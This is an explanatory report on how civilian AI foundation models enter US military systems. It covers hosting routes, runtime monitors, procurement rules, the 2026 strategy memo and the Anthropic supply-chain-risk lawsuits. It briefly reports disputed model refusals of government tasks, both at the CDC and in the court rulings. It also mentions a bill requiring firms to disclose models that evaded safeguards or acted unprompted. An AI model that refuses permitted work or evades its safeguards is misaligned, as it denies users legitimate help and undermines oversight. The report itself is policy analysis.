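# How the transfer of civilian AI foundation models into military systems is governed

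## What does a military take over when it adopts a civilian AI model?

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. Examples include Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT models and Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Their developers built them mainly for civilian customers, who use them to write software, answer questions and summarise documents. Armed forces now adapt the same models for intelligence, planning, cyber operations and work connected with weapons. Contracts, laws, licences and export rules each govern part of that transfer. How well they control it depends largely on who holds a copy of the model, who can change it and who can see what users do with it.

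### One model for a hospital and a headquarters

The model is a network of nodes, and the strength of each connection between them is stored as a number called a weight. Training adjusts the weights to improve the model's outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides development into stages. Developers first gather and clean data. In pre-training, they run the model over billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. They then refine it in post-training. They may fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples from one field, such as radiological images, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Developing a leading system from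 scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The end product is the trained weights, and anyone with a usable copy of them can run and alter the model.

Older military AI usually did one job. Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) started in 2017, used image-recognition networks to find and classify targets in battlefield data (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, *Code, Command, and Conflict*, 2025). Adapting a foundation model to a new job takes relatively little computing, because most of the computing went into building its general ability. In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024), writing at OpenAI, describes how a military could adapt a medical diagnosis model for battlefield triage or a customer-support model for intelligence analysis. The civilian and military uses require much the same skill of reading many notes, picking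 out what is urgent and putting it in plain words. Hickey notes that the military still needs to do research for its particular use, test the model in a military setting, and fit it to existing defence systems and hardware.

### Three layers of protection

A military that adopts a civilian AI model takes over the developer's safety measures to varying degrees. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described three layers of safety measures on the commercial version of Claude in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The case arose from a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over contract limits, but neither side contested this description.

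Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and follow the values its developer intended. The results are stored in the model's weights, so every copy has them, at least until someone trains that copy further. Runtime safeguards are separate software filters or monitors that run beside the model and can record, flag or block its use. They work only where someone runs them, and only people with access to their records can see what they detect. The usage policy is a set of contract terms that forbid certain uses of the model but do not technically prevent them. Anthropic, for example, had no technical means of enforcing its policy for military work, which allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

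Two versions of one model can differ in all of this. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency, had requests refused because it was using commercial Claude instead of Claude Gov, Anthropic's version for national security customers. Claude Gov also has a weaker runtime safeguard. Its monitor scores prompts for risk but cannot block anything, and Anthropic does not see the scores. A buyer can therefore learn little from a model's brand name about which protections come with it.

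### Four routes into a military system

| Route | Who holds the weights | Who can change the model | Who can see its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier-hosted model | The supplier, or a cloud company working with it | The supplier | The military, and the supplier as far as the contract allows |
| Installed copy on a closed network | The military, its contractor or its cloud host | The supplier, by delivering a replacement; the customer, if the contract and the set-up permit retraining | The military and those it admits |
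| Downloaded open-weight model | Anyone who downloads it | Anyone with the download, the skill and the chips | Only the user's own organisation |
| Distillation | Whoever trained the new model | Whoever trained the new model | Only the new model's owner |

OpenAI chose hosting for its February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the model runs only in the cloud, not on devices in the field. OpenAI runs and updates the classifiers (programs that sort permitted requests from forbidden ones), and its security-cleared engineers work alongside the customer. The document does not name the company whose machines hold the weights. A supplier in this position can adjust its safeguards while the service is running. OpenAI says it could also end the contract if the government broke the terms.

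A supplier has much less access to a model once the military runs an installed copy. Google sells Gemini in an "air-gapped" form, with no connection to outside networks. Sambi (2026), a Google Cloud vice-president, says it runs fully disconnected on hardware that Google supplies, and Google Cloud says it is authorised for US Secret and Top Secret work. Anthropic hands Claude Gov to the Pentagon or to a main contractor. The District Court for the Northern District of California found, on evidence that the government did not rebut, that Anthropic cannot then view prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The installed copy also does not change by itself, and updating it means training a new model to replace it.

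However, a model's location does not determine who controls its safeguards. *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (Axios, 2026) relayed a report that Google had agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own. Contracts can therefore give the same customer quite different powers over equally capable models from two suppliers.

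A military can adopt an open-weight model without any contact with its developer. The developer publishes the weights, usually under a licence, and a defence ministry can download them like anyone else. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that users can inspect such a model, adapt it and run it on their own premises without an internet connection. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that national security work requires open weights, because otherwise every deployment leaves the government dependent on a vendor, exposed to interruptions in service and unable to verify the model's behaviour. The risk of interruption applies more to hosted models than to installed ones, since Anthropic could not have switched off Claude Gov even at the height of its dispute with the Pentagon. Current methods also cannot determine most of a model's behaviour from its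 weights, so the owner of an open-weight model still has to test it to find out how it behaves. A clearer advantage is that the owner can retrain the model without asking anyone's permission.

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher" by using the teacher's outputs, without copying its weights. Bengio and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned its V3 model on reasoning from its R1 model for roughly $10,000, not counting V3's pre-training, and that much of R1's ability in mathematics, coding and document analysis carried over. DeepSeek was distilling its own model, but an outsider needs only enough access to a teacher to collect its answers. The teacher's developer might notice an unusual run of queries while the answers were being collected, but it would not see what a military later did with the student.

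### From the developer to the analyst

Most soldiers who use a model never deal with its developer. A brigade might, for example, use a tool that reads the night's patrol reports, intercepted messages and descriptions of drone images, then drafts a one-page intelligence summary. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies already advertise language models for drafting such briefings.

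The developer trains the model, including its safety training. A cloud host provides the classified computers it runs on. An integrator, such as Palantir, builds the developer's model into a military product, connects it to the brigade's reports and writes the standing instructions on what a summary should contain. Military testers then try it out. The same California court recorded that cloud providers and the Pentagon evaluated each new Claude model before approving it for operations. They gave it prompts that imitated real work and compared its behaviour with model baselines and human responses. Anthropic neither performed nor supervised these tests. A commander approves the finished tool and decides what the staff may base on its output. The operator, here an intelligence analyst, asks for the summary, may or may not check it, and passes it on.

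Suppose a patrol reports a convoy as "possibly military" and the model's summary drops the "possibly". The fault might lie in the model, but it might equally lie in the integrator's instruction to keep to one page, in test prompts that included no uncertain sightings, or in a schedule that gives the analyst four minutes to check the summary. If the military runs its own installed copy of the model, the developer, who knows the model's training best, cannot see the prompt that triggered the error, while the analyst who can see it knows almost nothing about the training.

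The parts of the chain also change separately. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of the 2017 project, used Claude until the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. In September 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that Maven had moved to other models months earlier. By then, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, was comparing Maven users' opinions of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. An analyst may keep using the same interface after such a switch, even though the new model has different safety training and typical errors.

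### What "dual-use" means

The Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement that 42 countries recognise, and EU Regulation 2021/821 define dual-use items as items, including software and technology, with both civilian and military uses. Read literally, this definition covers nearly every foundation model. But being dual-use does not by itself make an item's export subject to a licence, because governments work from lists of controlled items. In *Double-edged tech*, the think tank Centre for Future Generations reviewed the main multilateral lists and found none that explicitly classed advanced AI models as dual-use. Both frameworks also exclude software that is "generally available to the public", which would seem to include open-weight models.

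Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in 2025, used "dual-use" in a narrower sense. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, broadly trained model that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, public health or safety, such as helping to make biological weapons or exploiting software flaws. The definition depended on a model's most dangerous capabilities, regardless of who its customers were. The ability to write a brigade's morning summary would hardly have counted, although that is plainly a military use. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) objects to this emphasis, arguing that the focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons has hidden the use of AI already under way in military intelligence, surveillance and target acquisition.

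### Why a model is harder to control than a machine part

Export controls developed around physical goods, and they suit machine parts such as turbine blades well. A factory makes the blades in countable numbers, ships them across a border in crates and sells replacements when they wear out, and a blade's function doesn't change after export. By contrast, someone can copy a model's weights without removing the original, so the owner may not notice. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models from theft, puts the extra cost of reusing or fine-tuning a stolen copy at close to zero. Retraining can then adapt the copy to a task that no licensing officer reviewed, with no outward sign of the change.

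Meta's licence prohibited military applications of its open-weight models, but people allegedly used them for military work anyway. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) concludes from the episode that legal protections offer little practical security once weights are public. That conclusion does not depend much on whether the allegation is true, because a developer that withdraws a licence still cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

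Some points of control remain. Large models need specialised chips, which the Centre for Future Generations observes are easier to trace than data, algorithms or models. A copied model also becomes outdated quickly, because suppliers keep releasing stronger ones while the copy stays roughly as capable as it was, unless its holder has the people and computing power to improve it. According to Vincent, Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had made a mistake in relying on a single model, which might have fallen behind the frontier. A foreign army with a stolen copy runs the same risk and cannot order the next version, though it can download new open-weight models.

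## How does the United States bring commercial models into its military?

The Pentagon has no single process for buying an AI model. Before soldiers can use one on a classified network, someone must sign a contract, the government must clear the company to handle classified information, and a senior official must accept the risk of running the system. Since January 2026 the Pentagon has tried to speed up all these steps so that staff get each new model within 30 days of its public release.

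### The contract

The type of contract largely determines whose terms apply. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, describes five common routes in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026).

| Route | Where the terms come from | How far the Pentagon can change them |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial purchase | The supplier's standard terms | Only if the supplier agrees, often for more money |
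| AI feature added to an existing software licence | The original licence | Only by reopening the whole licence |
| Order from a General Services Administration schedule | A master agreement that this central purchasing agency negotiated | Very little |
| Negotiated procurement | Talks between buyer and supplier | A great deal, but slowly |
| "Other transaction" agreement | Whatever the two sides agree | A great deal |

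All but the last of these follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main rulebook for contracts. In a commercial purchase, it limits the government to roughly the terms other customers get. A supplier's usage policy, including any ban on particular uses, therefore applies unless the supplier agrees to change it.

An "other transaction" is an agreement outside that rulebook, which Congress allows for research, prototypes and some production. The parties can agree to give the military broad rights or to limit how it uses the model. They also have to agree how to settle disputes. Under an ordinary contract, a supplier that objects to the government's conduct usually has to keep working and claim money later under the Contract Disputes Act. That act does not cover other transactions (Tillipman 2026, *Military AI Policy by Contract*), so the supplier has only the remedies it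 negotiated. If an integrator such as Palantir holds the Pentagon contract, the developer may have no direct say, because its rights may depend on a separate commercial deal with the integrator.

### Clearance, security levels and permission to operate

A company that will handle classified information also needs a facility clearance, which is a government decision that the company can protect that information. A government agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor the application. Officials then examine the company's ownership, check for foreign influence, and vet its senior managers. Engineers who will see classified material need personal clearances. A developer without a facility clearance can still supply its model through a cleared cloud host or integrator.

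The Pentagon sorts cloud services into "impact levels" by the sensitivity of the information they hold. Levels 4 and 5 cover controlled but unclassified information, and Impact Level 6 (IL6) covers information classified up to Secret. IL7 is less clearly defined in public, but people in the field generally use the label for Top Secret and more tightly restricted work.

Finally, the system needs an authorization to operate (ATO). Assessors check its security controls, such as who can log in and what the system records, and a senior official decides whether to accept the remaining risk. An ATO applies to a particular system in a particular setting. Because it mainly covers security, a system could receive an ATO and still write misleading intelligence summaries, which would have to be caught by separate testing on realistic tasks. One part of the Pentagon can also accept another's ATO instead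 of repeating the work. This practice, called reciprocity, saves time but relies on the first assessment being sound.

### From Project Maven to GenAI.mil

AI companies were at first uneasy about military work. Google helped with Project Maven but decided not to renew its contract after employees protested in 2018, and it then ruled out building AI for weapons. OpenAI's terms of service banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024, and Google reversed its own ban in 2025, as The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* recounts.

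In July 2025 the Pentagon signed other transaction agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Intercept sued for records of the agreements and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. These describe much closer cooperation than a software purchase would involve. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting", to run seminars and to join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis. In return they could receive test datasets, briefings on military missions and Pentagon plans for adopting AI.

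The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest and that the public needs independent assessments. The objection is fair, although a developer knows things about its next model that outsiders can't. Its forecasts could be useful if the Pentagon had people able to check them.

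The Pentagon then made commercial models available to ordinary staff. In December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, a platform meant for all three million personnel, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* reports that over 1.3 million people used the platform in its first five months, writing tens of millions of prompts and setting up hundreds of thousands of agents (AI programs that carry out a task in several steps). The department says the platform cut many tasks "from months to days", but it gives no examples or measurements. The usage figures suggest that the platform is popular but don't measure how reliable its answers are.

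### The strategy memo of January 2026

The Department of War (2026) set out its current approach in a memo, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, which Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January. Hegseth wants an "AI-first" force and lists seven "pace-setting projects" to build it. GenAI.mil is one of them. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to executing the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Open Arsenal aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons within hours instead of years. Each project has one accountable leader, reports monthly and had six months to give its first demonstration.

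In his memo, Hegseth argues that military AI is a race and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. The memo gives no estimate of either risk, so the comparison is more a statement of priorities than a finding.

Hegseth told the Chief Digital and AI Office, which leads the Pentagon's AI work, to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of public release. This is to be a "primary procurement criterion", so a supplier that updates slowly could lose a sale even if its model is otherwise better. The deadline is easier to meet with a hosted model than on a closed network, where someone has to bring in the new weights, check that existing tools still work with them and get any new approval needed. The deadline is the same whether the new model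 is a minor revision or behaves quite differently from the old one.

To save time, Hegseth created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in statute. Many of the Pentagon's procedures for testing and approving software are its own policy, so the board can waive them. The memo lists authorizations to operate, testing, certification and contracting among the areas with "blockers" to eliminate.

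The memo gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days to add standard "any lawful use" language to any Pentagon contract for AI services. The clause removes the extra limits that a supplier's usage policy would otherwise impose. It doesn't legalise anything, but the Pentagon is the first to judge what the law allows. Tillipman points out that a supplier that disagrees would usually get a ruling only months or years after the use. Anthropic refused to drop two of its restrictions, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk.

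The 180 days ended on 8 July 2026, and there is no public confirmation that the Pentagon met the deadline. It had made progress with the largest suppliers. OpenAI's February agreement allows use for "all lawful purposes". On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX (now the parent of xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to deploy their technology on IL6 and IL7 networks for what its press release called "lawful operational use". The contracts may be worded differently. LexBlog noted after Hegseth's January speech that the Pentagon had not yet released its standard wording. The May agreements are also not evidence about smaller contracts, or about AI features that arrive through an existing office-software licence.

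In 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, which say that systems should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Hegseth's memo does not mention them. Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", it redefines responsible AI to require that models have no ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers and no usage policy limits on lawful military applications. Tillipman reads the second requirement as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms, since a model that refuses a lawful order also limits how the military can use it. The wording allows but does not require that reading. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a law firm's advice to contractors, suggests that some companies may need separate military and civilian products.

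Hegseth also gave the Chief Digital and AI Office 90 days, until 9 April, to create benchmarks for "model objectivity", which would be another primary procurement criterion. The memo does not define objectivity. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a legal commentary, criticizes the memo for giving contracting officers no way to judge whether a model complies.

*Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes guidance that John Tenaglia, the Pentagon's head of contracting policy, issued on 20 October. The guidance implements a July 2025 executive order in which President Trump told agencies to buy only language models that are truthful, neutral and nonpartisan. Its templates cover choosing what a supplier must disclose, requesting bids and writing the contract. Buyers must obtain enough information to decide whether a model complies, but according to the guidance, contractors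 further from the original developer will generally have less to offer. An integrator selling a product built on another company's model could therefore struggle to provide much. The templates also rely on suppliers' documents, which are weaker evidence than results from a test that every model must take.

The executive order requires models to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory", and this requirement would make a good military test. Testers could give a model conflicting patrol reports about whether a convoy is military and check whether its summary preserves the conflict. A model could do well on this test and still show political bias, or the reverse, so a commander would learn little from a single objectivity score.

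### Which earlier rules remain

Hegseth's memo told officials to align existing AI guidance with it but did not repeal any policies by name. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) warned that commanders could interpret the old and new policies differently. For example, the memo omits the 2020 ethical principles but does not withdraw them.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump rescinded NSM-25, President Biden's memorandum of 24 October 2024, which had been the main national security policy on AI. CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* had called it by far the most comprehensive statement of its kind yet. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded it, also rescinded "associated guidance". That appears to include a companion framework that listed forbidden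 uses of AI and set minimum safeguards for high-impact ones.

Trump's replacement policy tells agencies to adopt commercial and open-source AI quickly from a range of suppliers. It gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to revise their buying processes so they can bring in advanced models from several companies. Agencies must also ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable a model the military depends on, degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This requirement is much harder to meet for a hosted model than for an installed copy.

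Trump also ordered agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the new policy. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year. A law firm's summary published by Mondaq interprets the order to end contracts as a threat to companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. That passage of the memorandum does not mention usage limits, but a supplier could easily draw the same conclusion.

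The Constitution, surveillance law and other statutes still apply, and the memorandum itself bars unauthorised or unlawful surveillance. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons also stayed in force, with an update due by 3 September. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the civil liberties group EPIC accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. The memorandum does require officials to comply with existing law, so the main loss is the specific procedures that told them in advance how to do so. It orders a new governance policy for national security systems within 90 days, and that policy will determine how much of the old framework returns.

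In early 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA) proposed a similar "any lawful" purpose clause for civilian agencies, which have their own rules. Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, reports that the GSA adopted contract language, effective 19 October, with some of the changes industry groups had requested.

### What Congress has done

Congress shapes military buying mainly through the annual National Defense Authorization Act. According to GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?*, the act for fiscal year 2026 set up groups to write AI frameworks and standards, created several pilot programmes and encouraged the use of commercial AI. Section 224 requires the secretary of defense to establish one or more institutes for national security AI research. These measures could give the Pentagon more expertise, but they do not limit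 what it may do with a commercial model.

However, Gledhill warned in *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* that some changes in the draft of that act would reduce the cost data that suppliers disclose and weaken requirements to test whether products work as promised.

The bills for 2027 continue to favour commercial buying. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) compared the House and Senate versions in July. The House would exempt commercial products from certain contract clauses and speed up reforms that Congress ordered the year before. The Senate would test placing commercial buying experts in selected programmes, but would delay a central office for commercial purchases until the Pentagon improves its guidance. Both versions would make "government purpose rights" the default. These generally let the government share a contractor's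 technical information with other companies doing government work, which could make it easier to replace a supplier. The Senate version does not address how they would apply to commercial suppliers and subcontractors. By mid-October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), the full House had passed its bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own, so the text could still change.

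Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, have proposed a bill that would impose reporting requirements on companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The companies would have to tell the Pentagon who has access to their model weights and whether their models have evaded safeguards or acted without prompting. They would have to report thefts of weights and similar incidents within 72 hours, and serious vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour within seven days of recognising them as material. They would also have to certify every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

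The bill would give the Pentagon much more information about its suppliers' security, but it would be less useful for problems that arise in military use. A developer that cannot see prompts or outputs on a classified network cannot report a failure there unless the military tells it first. The $100 million threshold could also exclude a small company whose tool many units rely on.

### Speed, suppliers and oversight

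The Pentagon argues that delaying adoption is itself dangerous. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Under Secretary Emil Michael has said the military has historically made too little use of AI. Civilian models now improve so quickly that a year-long approval process could deliver one that is already several releases behind. A newer model may also be safer, because developers fix known faults between releases.

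The case for several suppliers is easier to demonstrate. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) blames Biden's memorandum for "single-vendor dependencies that left our warfighters exposed". Whatever the cause, the Pentagon did depend on Claude, the first leading model on its classified networks. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that commanders relied on it so heavily that the government would have used its legal powers to keep it if Anthropic had tried to withdraw it. In October, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) still described it as unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. However, the reports it cites on the difficulty of removing Claude date from March, and by September the Pentagon expected to finish moving off Claude within weeks.

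Of the eight companies in the May agreements, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle are there largely as cloud providers, and Nvidia is chiefly a chipmaker, so the agreements do not give the Pentagon eight interchangeable models. Even if the Pentagon can switch freely between models, it can end up depending on the company that integrates them. In his memo, Hegseth tells programme managers to buy modular systems with interfaces that other companies can connect to without the main contractor's help. Yet in August 2026 the Pentagon gave Palantir up to $244 million in work without competitive bidding. Wakeman (2026), in *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work*, found that a memo ordered agencies to look for uses for Palantir's software but did not address the justifications that such contracts require.

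More suppliers and faster updates also mean more work for the people who check the models. If five developers each released a major model every three months, the Pentagon would have 20 new models to assess each year, with 30 days to assess each one, and every model might behave differently in each tool that uses it. *Governance as a "Blocker"* argues that the Pentagon is expanding its power to waive checks while retirements, buyouts and job cuts shrink the workforce that has to decide which checks are safe to waive. Contracting staff are also learning new rules. *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations* explains that the Pentagon began rewriting its procurement regulations in December 2025 and put interim versions into effect on 1 February, before the formal period for public comment.

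The administration still plans to test models. Trump's June memorandum calls for an AI test range and for standard methods of testing national security models, which are due for White House review by 3 October. With these, evaluators could reuse much of their work from one model to the next, which would make a 30-day schedule more realistic. But the memorandum provides for publication only "where appropriate", so outsiders may never learn how demanding the tests are. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* recommends that Congress write protections into the 2027 defence act instead. Statutory requirements would be slower to adapt to new models, but the Barrier Removal Board could not waive them.

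## Can a supplier limit how the US military uses its model?

A supplier can limit military use of its model if the Pentagon accepts the limit in a contract, as it did with Anthropic for about two years. The Pentagon can also refuse and buy from someone else. When Anthropic wouldn't drop a limit, Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk under two statutes. This label shuts a company out of certain federal systems on security grounds. In August 2026, a California court ruled against him under one statute, but in September an appeals court in Washington ruled for him under the other, so Anthropic remains shut out.

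### From contract talks to a ban

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave a detailed account of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, most of which both sides accept. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to add Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and allow Claude to be used "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

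Lethal autonomous warfare would mean letting Claude identify a target, decide that the conditions for an attack are met and launch the strike, with no person making the decision. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet do this reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. Part of his objection to mass surveillance was technical too, since Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He also argued that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

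Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary, exchanged emails and draft contract wording from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers if it wanted to. In January he also published a long essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and news reports quoted Hegseth saying that the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

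The two men met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it considers essential to national defence. Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, found these threats hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

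Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told every company that does business with the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence.

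The formal justification came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page memo dated 2 March, Hegseth signed a determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered its organisations to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

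Government lawyers later conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for his order to cut all commercial ties. According to the legal summary *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the Justice Department told the California court that the designation still let contractors use Claude for work outside the Pentagon, and that they could use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system unless the Pentagon separately told them not to. Hegseth's original post in February had not made these limits clear.

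In his memo, Michael justified distrusting Anthropic by claiming that the company might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation, had demanded an approval role in operational decisions, and had become hostile in the press. He later said the "approval role" referred to the 4 December meeting, where, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said officials would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the limits. Still, a commander would have reason to dislike having to call a company during a battle.

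Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in an overseas operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news report on the appeal, identifies the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, citing press reports in the court record. Michael wrote that the question "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company didn't object to that use. The court record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about law, morality or Claude's ability to do the job.

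### Two statutes, two rulings

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws. The first, section 3252 of Title 10, grew out of concern in Congress in 2010 that global technology supply chains left military systems open to attack. The second, section 4713 of Title 41, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Both laws define "supply chain risk" in similar terms, but some important words differ.

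| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What the agency must decide first | The exclusion is necessary, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
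| Which court reviews it | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 25 September 2026, by 2 votes to 1 |

Lin held that section 3252 covers covert acts such as hacking or planting malicious code, not a supplier openly insisting on contract terms. By then the government had stopped defending its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude after the Pentagon had installed it, and argued instead that a future version might arrive with hidden changes. Lin answered that many defence software suppliers could attempt the same thing, and that the Pentagon tests each new Claude model and decides when to install it. On her reading, Anthropic differed from other suppliers only in having asked questions and explained its refusal in public.

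She also found that the Pentagon had skipped a step required by Section 3252. The secretary must tell Congress which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work, but Hegseth did not discuss any such measures in the six identical letters he sent to congressional committees.

A month later the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under section 4713 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had stopped it from doing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion". He also reasoned that the dispute over the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. In the majority's view, a company that shapes a model so that it won't do certain things is manipulating the product in a way that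 could deny its function to the user.

The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", in a passage that Bot Mutiny quotes. Anthropic's lack of a remote switch for installed copies did not settle the matter, because the Pentagon would need new versions and, the majority wrote, "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". In the majority's view, Hegseth could also choose "a clean break" instead of examining every use of Claude by every main contractor.

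Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the surrounding words, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that the statute applies only to intentionally subversive and deceptive conduct, not to "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that whichever supplier replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and being designated. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May she had called the government's decision "a spectacular overreach" and Rao had described AI models as "a fundamental black box".

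Under the majority's reading, every leading developer could fall within "manipulate" if motive is irrelevant, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. Their main remaining protection would be the rule that an exclusion must be necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available, which the majority applied leniently when it accepted the clean break. The majority's reasoning also shifts between contractual restrictions and trained ones. Hegseth objected to two contract terms that Anthropic could not technically enforce on military networks, but the court relied heavily on restrictions trained into the model. The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention came from commercial Claude, so they are weak evidence about the military version.

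### Where the courts still conflict

The two courts could reach different answers about supply-chain risk because the statutes are worded differently. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. The difference in wording does not explain why the courts disagreed about the government's reasons for acting.

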